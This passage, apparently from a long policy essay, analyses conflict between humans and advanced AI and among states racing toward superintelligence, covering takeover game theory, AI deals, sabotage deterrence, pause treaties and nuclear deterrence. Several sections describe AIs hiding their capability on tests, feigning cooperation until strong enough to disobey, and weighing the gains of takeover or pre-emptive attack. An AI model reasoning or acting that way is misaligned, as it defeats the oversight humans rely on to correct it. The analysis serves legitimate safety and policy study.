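The outcome depends on how much the AI would gain by taking over instead of cooperating. If it would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation can be stable, because neither side does better by changing its choice. If the AI would gain, humans who understand this will strike first, and the AI, expecting that, will fight. Saklakov argues that only conflict is stable once the gain is zero or more. That seems slightly too strong at exactly zero, where the AI has no reason to switch to fighting, but any positive gain makes cooperation unstable. Conflict can also break out if humans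 wrongly suspect that the AI would gain by taking over.

Several assumptions make the model more pessimistic than necessary. If a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, the patient AI in the first example should try only if its chance of success is at least about 52%, even if trying means giving up only one step's reward. The first AIs able to attempt a takeover might have a much lower chance. Saklakov also relies on a theorem that agents with almost any randomly chosen goal will avoid shutdown, but developers do not choose an AI's goals at random.

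The model also fixes the chance of a shutdown, although humans could change it. If they reduced it from 1% to 0.1% at each step, the patient AI would accept a loss of only about 8 to take over, instead of 49. Threatening an AI less often could therefore make it more peaceful, though it would also give people less protection from an AI that was hostile anyway. An AI might also have other reasons to take over. In the model, a takeover only protects the rewards the AI already earns. If a takeover also doubled them, it would be worth 198 before subtracting losses, compared with 100 for cooperating with no danger of shutdown.

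The assumption most likely to fail is that both sides know each other's incentives. Saklakov himself thinks it may be too hard to compute whether an advanced AI would gain by taking over. Without that knowledge, humans would still have to guess how likely the AI is to be harmless.

### Missing the moment

People may also misjudge how strong the AI is. The philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and finds many reasons to expect such mistakes. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its scores on ability tests. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and trained systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient tool.

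An AI could make these mistakes more likely. If humans would stop a highly capable AI as soon as they recognised it, such an AI does better by appearing less capable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) concludes that tests then fail to reveal an AI's capability exactly when people need to know it.

States have hidden their strength too. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to make real compromises. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan could not simply correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Japan attacked and won the war.

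It can be just as hard to judge an opponent's aims. Powell describes how Britain and France made ever larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s, hoping that each would satisfy it. Hitler had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia before Britain became confident that it could not satisfy him, and by then the concessions had made Germany stronger. People might similarly give an AI that acts friendly more computers and permissions until they could no longer take them back.

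Clear warnings would help, but most warnings will probably be ambiguous. Suppose that one advanced AI in 100 is hostile, and that a test flags 90% of hostile AIs and 5% of harmless ones. A flagged AI is still about 85% likely to be harmless. If hostile AIs hide well enough that the test catches only 30% of them, the figure rises to 94%. By the table above, an alarm that unreliable would justify unplugging an AI at a cost of 0.01, but not an attack at a cost of 0.1. After several false alarms, people might not even be willing to unplug the AI.

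### Would the AI strike early or wait?

Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace while their power increases, which suggests that an AI that is growing stronger has reason to wait. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak and rising states have sometimes gone to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

A particular AI may also be in decline even as AI in general advances, so one that expects its developers to replace it might act despite a small chance of success. An AI might also act early because it expects humans to strike first. Humans who openly prepare a preventive strike could therefore provoke the attack they fear.

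An AI that expects to survive has more reason to wait, especially while it still depends on human labour. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI which obeys only because people threaten to delete it will pretend to cooperate until it is strong enough to disobey. If so, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI was safe. The evidence would be stronger if the AI had passed up real chances to escape that it did not think were tests.

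Humans could therefore face a weak attack early, from an AI that is about to lose its chance, or a strong attack later, from one that has waited. The early attack would be much easier to survive.

### Making a deal instead

Bargaining could give both sides an alternative to fighting. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what a deal with an AI would involve and whether one is worth considering. The most detailed proposals concern AIs that have the wrong goals but are still too weak to take over.

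*Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining major control over the future. People would pay such an AI to reveal that its goals differ from theirs, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it knows about. The AI might accept because it expects a more capable model to replace it soon and cannot count on that model to share its goals. It may also want something cheap, such as a donation to a cause it cares about.

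If an AI cares only about how much of the future it controls, the smallest share it should accept is:

its chance of winning a fight / its confidence that humans will pay

An AI with a 1% chance of winning and 20% confidence that humans would keep their promise would want at least 5% of the future. With a 60% chance of winning and the same confidence, it would want 300%, which nobody can offer. The losses it would suffer in fighting would lower these figures somewhat, but a strong AI would still need to trust humans much more than a weak one would for any deal to be possible.

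AIs have good reasons not to trust human promises. They usually cannot enforce a contract in court, because they are not legal persons. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that humans have a lot of control over what AIs see and remember. Developers sometimes train AIs on invented documents, so an AI might suspect that an offer is another test.

Redwood Research suggests an independent foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The developer would pay the foundation, which would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. Developers could also build a reputation by keeping small promises to today's models and paying immediately for help that they can check right away. This seems sensible, though a record of small payments is weak evidence that people would hand over something very valuable after the danger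 had passed.

Promises from the AI are harder to trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends focusing on things people can verify quickly. For example, an AI could show that it had deliberately done badly on a test, or point out where earlier copies had worked together to sabotage research. A promise never to attempt a takeover is worth much less, because people may learn it was false only when the takeover begins.

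*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a similar problem between states, in which one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and tries to convince a rival that it will not abuse that advantage. The rival receives a message and has to decide whether to attack before the advantage arrives. A friendly message from an AI would prove very little, since a hostile AI could send the same one. Fearon's work on crises suggests that a signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere side would be unwilling to make. An AI could send such a signal by showing people how to contain it, provided they could check that it had not kept other ways to escape.

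Fearon also suggests that a rising side might avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. An AI could leave chip factories under human control, or accept a limit on its computing power. Goldstein recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities increase, but warns that two likely subjects of negotiation, an AI's right to improve itself and the human right to switch it off, are especially hard to settle because each directly changes how strong the two sides will be the next time they negotiate. His analysis excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, because such an AI would lose so little by fighting that it would have little reason to bargain.

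AI might help enforce agreements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI agent could carry out a promise automatically under complicated conditions, or make itself more trustworthy by committing to erase private information. The same ability would make threats more believable, which could help extortionists and leave no way to back down in a crisis. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that any arrangement would have to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. Such an arrangement is most likely to work if people make it while they still have leverage.

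There may be little time to make a deal with an AI. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if AI improves very quickly, it could go almost directly from being too weak to need a deal to being too strong to accept one. It is also unclear who could make an offer on behalf of humanity. An AI company can promise money, computing time or a quiet retirement for an old model, but it has no right to give away a share of the world's future. One reader of that article expected governments to strongly disapprove of private companies that negotiated with AIs they knew to be misaligned. Governments would have more authority to bargain, but they would have to trust one another, and some might prefer to sabotage a rival's AI project before there was an AI to bargain with.

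## Could states stop such an AI before it is built?

The best-known plan for preventing superintelligence relies on the threat of sabotage, which is meant to deter states from trying to build it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect a government that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence to fear for its survival, because the rival might use the AI to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. The government would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. If every major power knows that the others will do this, none of them should start such a project.

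At this stage governments would be spying on and attacking data centres run by other humans, so they would not face a capability gap. The commitment problem would also give them a strong motive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American promises to use a superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

### A ladder of sabotage

The plan starts with espionage, since a government has to know what its rival is doing. It then escalates to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack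 on one would kill fewer people.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other would destroy it in response. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that sabotage is a less reliable response than nuclear retaliation and that its victims may not know who did it. The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM reverses the nuclear logic because it relies on a constant threat to strike first, while peace in the Cold War depended on second-strike forces that made a first strike pointless.

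Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and say that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit, because a project that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. They call such attacks pre-emptive, but most would be preventive in the sense used here, since the rival would not be about to attack anyone. Their answer deals with Wildeford's objection, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would work.

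### Can a government see what its rival is doing?

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but they may be poor guides to AI progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had used much less hardware than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

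Spies could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a new type of model that was a breakthrough. Each side would also have good reason to spread false information about its progress. And a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so monitoring could speed up the race.

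Inspections would help, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to give governments the leverage to demand them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when its threat applies. It could instead threaten other targets, such as factories unrelated to AI, but that looks more like blackmail than self-defence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, so capable intelligence services can already see a lot. This is probably true for now, but companies that expect sabotage will improve their security, and their rivals will then see less.

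### Where would the line be?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help. They consider this the most likely route to a decisive lead and a plausible way to lose control of a superintelligence. MIRI objects that this line leaves very little margin for error. An AI that can run research projects may be only slightly more capable than a commercial AI that writes software by itself. A rival could approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. A government prepared to strike when AIs do all of the research would also have to decide what to do when they do 90% or 95% of it.

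MIRI adds that people might not recognise a recursion in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The threshold is unclear, but nobody seems to want to test it.

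The generals' example is a good reply to anyone who demands an exact threshold. But a vague threshold is much more dangerous when the two sides cannot see the same facts. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a rival's AI could take over the last few research tasks without any visible sign.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that the threat is not credible. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and Mazarr writes that neither could hit all of the other's targets without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attackers would not have to hit everything. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. The supply chain for the best chips is also so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

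Delaying a project is easier than stopping it. MIRI notes that developers can restore a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts its training. It also notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage destroyed 11% of a project's chips, a training run that should have taken 100 days would take about 112. To stretch it to 1,000 days, the attackers would have to destroy 90% of the chips and prevent the rival from replacing them. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

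Sabotage might also become harder with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that making AI projects very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage would leave only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. They also think such protection would take so much time and effort that a project would fall behind.

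### Would the threat prevent a race or start a war?

The RAND critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a government that gives up its AI project loses the same thing it would lose to sabotage. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 100. If sabotage is the only penalty, the project is worth trying unless sabotage works at least 99% of the time. If sabotage works 90% of the time, deterrence needs an extra punishment for failed attempts, worth more than 10 times the cost of the project. Punishment on that scale probably means attacking things other than data centres, which is much more likely to lead to war.

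Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could gain time, but a weaker argument that it could prevent superintelligence.

The remaining danger is a war that neither side wanted. Mazarr expects both governments to watch each other with near paranoia, and he and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would also have a reason to hurry, because whichever finished first could block the other's attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. Without a way to disrupt its rivals' projects, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war. *Superintelligence and the Triple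 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race is dangerous in itself, and that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

MAIM's defenders seem right that governments would be tempted to attack even without a written doctrine. An agreed escalation ladder could make those attacks less confusing, but it would not make the targets easier to detect or reach. Mazarr finds little sign that the American or Chinese government expects to suffer a sudden strategic defeat because of AI, so for now neither has much reason to start a conflict over it.

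### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

A government can also act first by deploying its own AI before its rival does. This is what "preemption" means in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model that the finance researcher David Tan first released in December 2025. Tan compares it with a nuclear first strike. The strike costs I and has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons, which wins a prize V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. Waiting keeps the peace and is worth 0, so striking pays only if:

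V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth more than 102. If the chance of success is 95%, the prize need only be worth more than about 6.3, so a more reliable first strike is much more tempting. A more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. If D were 1,000, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,002 at a 50% chance of success and about 54 at 95%.

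In Tan's AI race, π is the chance that the new AI does what its makers want. If it does, the side that deployed it gets V and the other side gets nothing. If it does not, both sides lose D, including the one that waited. The first to deploy can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected damage is the same for both, so it cancels out, and deploying first pays if:

V > I / π

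For deploying to beat waiting, the prize now has to be worth only 2 at even odds, or about 1.05 if the AI is 95% likely to be safe, however large D is. Suppose the prize is worth 50 and the odds are even. The side that deploys can expect to lose 26, but the side that waits can expect to lose 50, so each would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy. At even odds, this holds for any prize between 2 and 102, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". The range widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

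The problem gets worse when a side believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 49%, then with the same I and D it would deploy for any prize, however small. Tan points out that several AI companies justify their haste this way.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy anyway. It is easy to relax this. If the rival deploys with chance q when the first side waits, and otherwise nobody does, the prize must be worth more than (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π. With the same numbers and even odds, that gives:

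| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to justify deploying first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 0% | 102 |

The nuclear standoff and the AI race are at opposite ends of this table. Sabotage, a treaty or anything else that makes the rival less likely to go ahead moves the AI race towards the nuclear case. Even a 10% chance of stopping the rival makes a noticeable difference.

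*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. In a simplified version of its model, two equal states can either race, with a 15% chance of disaster, or pause until the AI is safe. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and a disaster is worth −C to both. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that breaks the pause and is sure to win the race can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. That is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3, so neither state gains by breaking the pause if a disaster is a few times as bad as a victory is good.

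But if the rival is already racing, joining the race is better by 0.425 whatever the value of C, because the disaster counts equally against both choices, as it does in Tan's model. So both the race and the pause can be stable, and governments need some reason to trust that the other side has stopped.

Tan also proposes sharing the benefits of winning. If the winner had to give its rival about 49.5% of them, neither side would deploy too early with the numbers above. But this raises the commitment problem again, because the winner would have to keep that promise after gaining overwhelming power. Tan adds that monitoring reduces the pressure to rush only while both sides are far from finishing. A government that learned its rival was nearly done might rush out an unsafe AI of its own.

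### A verified international halt

Governments could avoid that final sprint by stopping much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any new AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models well below the level of today's best. People could keep using existing models.

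The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the banned amount of computation. But 100 such sets of chips, secretly linked, could in principle reach it in two weeks, so inspectors would have to notice when somebody bought $50 million worth of chips in small lots.

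A limit on computing power would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given result fell to a third each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would do what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. This is probably the hardest part of their proposal to verify, because a small research group can work on algorithms using much less electricity than a data centre.

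Compared with MAIM, the halt sets a limit that governments can measure and that is much further from danger. It still needs enforcement. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions against countries that don't join, and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja want verification and hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept it. The two camps disagree mainly about how early to stop and whether agreement or threats should come first.

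The halt would also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that the political will does not exist. Some contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues) doubt that traditional arms control suits AGI at all, and suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

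Opinion has moved since the MIRI draft appeared, but not as far as support for a halt. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, on 8 September 2026. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, common standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Companies would still be racing under this plan, but more slowly and with more outside scrutiny. The MIRI proposal remains a draft and lacks the government backing it needs.

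### Riding it out

RAND's alternative assumes that nobody will stop the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that no rival could expect to gain much by attacking. They think it should do this instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They take the idea from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mueller is also one of MAIM's RAND critics.

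Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up with it in AI, and disperse, conceal and protect its own data centres. Hospitals, power companies and other essential services would prepare to keep working during disruption.

Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through many small advances that each take years to turn into power. If he is right, neither side should face a sudden defeat, and Powell's work on war suggests that slow shifts in power are much less likely than rapid ones to cause war. But if AI repeatedly improved itself and reached superintelligence within a few months, a resilient country might survive its rival's first attacks and still fall too far behind to catch up.

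A big practical advantage of resilience is that one country can start without anyone else's agreement. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would help against a foreign government, a criminal or a rogue AI. But protecting the AI industry itself could make a rogue AI harder to stop. Dispersed, hidden data centres with spare power are difficult for an enemy to disable, so they could also be difficult for anyone to shut down once an AI had taken them over. They would also make it harder to carry out the inspections that a halt requires. A government that chose this strategy would need a reliable way to switch off its own machines.

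Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is still advice from researchers, though others at RAND are developing its theme. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the countries that cope best with AI's accidents and misuse will gain most from it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn the polarised debate into concrete plans, including a security architecture that maintains stability among competing powers.

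A state's ability to survive an attack deters attackers only if it can still retaliate. Mazarr wants an equivalent of guaranteed nuclear retaliation, with enough ways to respond that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, which could leave even a well-prepared rival unable to retaliate.

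## Could a superior attacker disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied way for a weak state to hold off a much stronger one. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, no other body of strategic thought quite rivals nuclear deterrence theory in richness and complexity. Fearon points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally.

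This protection depends on a second-strike force. If an attacker with much better AI could destroy or block every weapon, the protection would disappear. Otherwise, nuclear arsenals would be an example of a defence that holds despite a large capability gap.

### What a disarming strike requires

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to stop a rival from retaliating in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons, cut the links that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fires.

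Missile silos are the easiest nuclear targets to find because they never move. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and that missiles in silos can launch faster than any other nuclear force. Many nuclear states plan to fire as soon as their sensors detect an attack, so the silos may be empty when the attacker's missiles arrive.

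Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which drive between hiding places. Suppose an attacker spots a truck and fires a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. A truck travelling at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within 30 km by then. A missile from a nearby submarine might take only 10 minutes, which would cut the distance to 10 km and the area where the truck could be to a ninth. If the defender doubled the truck's speed, that area would be four times larger. The attacker could avoid the problem by steering the missile in flight to follow the truck, but it would have to watch the truck the whole time.

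Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but the sea distorts it and is full of other noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. One can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could still lose most of its cities.

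The attacker would also have to hit all these targets at nearly the same time, because an attack on some of them would warn the rest.

### Why 99% is not enough

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy every launcher, just as people trying to delete an AI must delete every copy. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 90% chance for each, it would destroy 90 on average but have practically no chance of destroying all 100.

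The result is very different if the failures are not independent. Suppose all the attacker's missiles rely on one tracking system that has a 1% chance of failing, and they always hit when it works. The chance of destroying any particular launcher is still 99%, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now 99% too. If the tracking system fails, all the launchers survive.

The defender's weapons may also share a weakness, such as a single command system. If the attacker has an 80% chance of disabling that system, and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that nobody retaliates is:

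0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 87%

Even if the attacker had only a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, it would escape immediate retaliation 80% of the time. A more capable attacker might therefore gain more from finding one fault that affects all the launchers than from hunting them individually.

Nuclear states try to avoid such a fault. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that cutting the command links would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to destroy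 the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

### The case that AI could help the attacker

The argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy is older than the current concern about AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found in 2017 that missiles had become much more accurate since the Cold War. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion, which causes less fallout. Pimpale thinks that future strikes of this kind might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and that leaders might be more willing to order them.

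Pimpale argues that disarming a major nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine and could also search for missile trucks. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived.

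This argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which measures the offence-defence balance in money. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so defence is a poor investment. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defence would become the better investment. That would take a hundredfold fall in price, but the tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

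Even a tenfold fall may be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31% to 51% of their money on production, including materials and launch operations, and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, so a tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale points out that an instrument that satellites use for navigation can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price mostly covers research and testing. This is a good reason to expect some components to become much cheaper, but it applies less clearly to fuel, metal and factory work.

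### How the weaker side could respond

Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that AI could help an attacker search for nuclear weapons, by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and by checking far more satellite images for missile trucks than human analysts could. They doubt that this would be enough, because the defender could respond in many cheap ways. A state can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks, or play recordings of submarines underwater, all without AI as good as the attacker's.

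AI could also improve the deception. Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who proposed digital vermin, thinks it may do more to confuse an attacker than to inform one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine". Geist also argues that combining data from all the sensors may be too hard for any computer. This argument is weaker, because problems that are intractable in general often have easy cases. But an attacker planning a disarming strike cannot settle for a nearly correct answer, even though one would be good enough for many other problems.

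Fearon's main objection is that nobody could test the plan. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and a simulation would depend on guesses about the enemy's secrets. An AI might estimate the chance of success, but its government would have no good way to check the estimate. Fearon also mentions alternatives to ordinary missiles, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that could travel thousands of miles. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could put submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's navy.

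These replies depend on the defender having time to respond. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. But for part of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but if an attacker improved much faster, the defender might be in greater danger before it could adapt.

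Some improvements would also be hard to notice. A rival could see thousands of new satellites and would have years to prepare, but it might not notice that an AI had suddenly become much better at analysing data the attacker already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very rapid improvement in AI could change their conclusion, although they expect politics and military bureaucracy to slow its use.

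Experts also disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy every weapon. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal is of little use, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so the ability to limit the damage is worth having. A leader who took this view might attack without being sure of destroying every weapon, though probably only if war already seemed unavoidable.

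These responses have their own dangers. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing its command links may let junior officers decide when to launch, or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. These measures make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but an accidental war more likely. Governments might take them merely because they expect a rival's AI to improve.

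### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence is much more useful after a first strike than on its own. Suppose the attacker in the example with 100 launchers can also stop 90% of the missiles that survive. If each surviving launcher has one missile with one warhead, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37% to 90%.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines how well the United States could defend itself against a few missiles from North Korea. Such a missile would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, and its flight has three phases.

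In the boost phase, the rocket engines burn for three to five minutes. The exhaust is easy to see, and the missile has usually not released any decoys yet, but the defender has little time to reach it. To protect the whole continental United States from North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18, an interceptor has to hit the missile within about 145 seconds of launch. The defender needs about 45 seconds to detect the missile and work out where to aim, leaving about 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight. An interceptor with a top speed of 5 km a second would cover less than 500 km in that time because it has to accelerate. The American Physical Society found no safe place on land, at sea or in the air from which such an interceptor could always arrive in time.

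Interceptors in orbit could pass over North Korea, but they would keep moving, so most would be somewhere else when a missile took off. The American Physical Society estimates that the United States would need at least 1,600 interceptors to have one in range of a single Hwasong-18 at all times, and about 16,000 to counter ten launched together. Older liquid-fuel missiles burn for longer, so 400 interceptors could counter one and about 4,000 could counter ten. These figures assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision would raise the number needed against ten liquid-fuel missiles to about 5,500.

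In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives the defender more time. But there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon travels exactly like a warhead. The attacker can put the warhead inside one balloon and release many empty ones. The United States has 44 interceptors for this phase and would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. That is enough for about ten objects, so one missile with ten convincing balloons could use up the whole supply.

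These interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, all under scripted conditions. If each shot had a 55% chance of success and misses were independent, four shots would stop a warhead 96% of the time, and four shots at each of ten warheads would stop all ten 66% of the time. But if the interceptors miss because of a shared design flaw, or because they cannot distinguish the warhead from a decoy balloon, extra shots may not help. The enemy could also attack the radars, or blind them with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which might also disable electronics on the ground.

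The final phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance separates light decoys from the warhead, but only in about the last ten seconds. With so little time, an interceptor has to be based close to the warhead's target, so each base can defend only a small area, such as one city.

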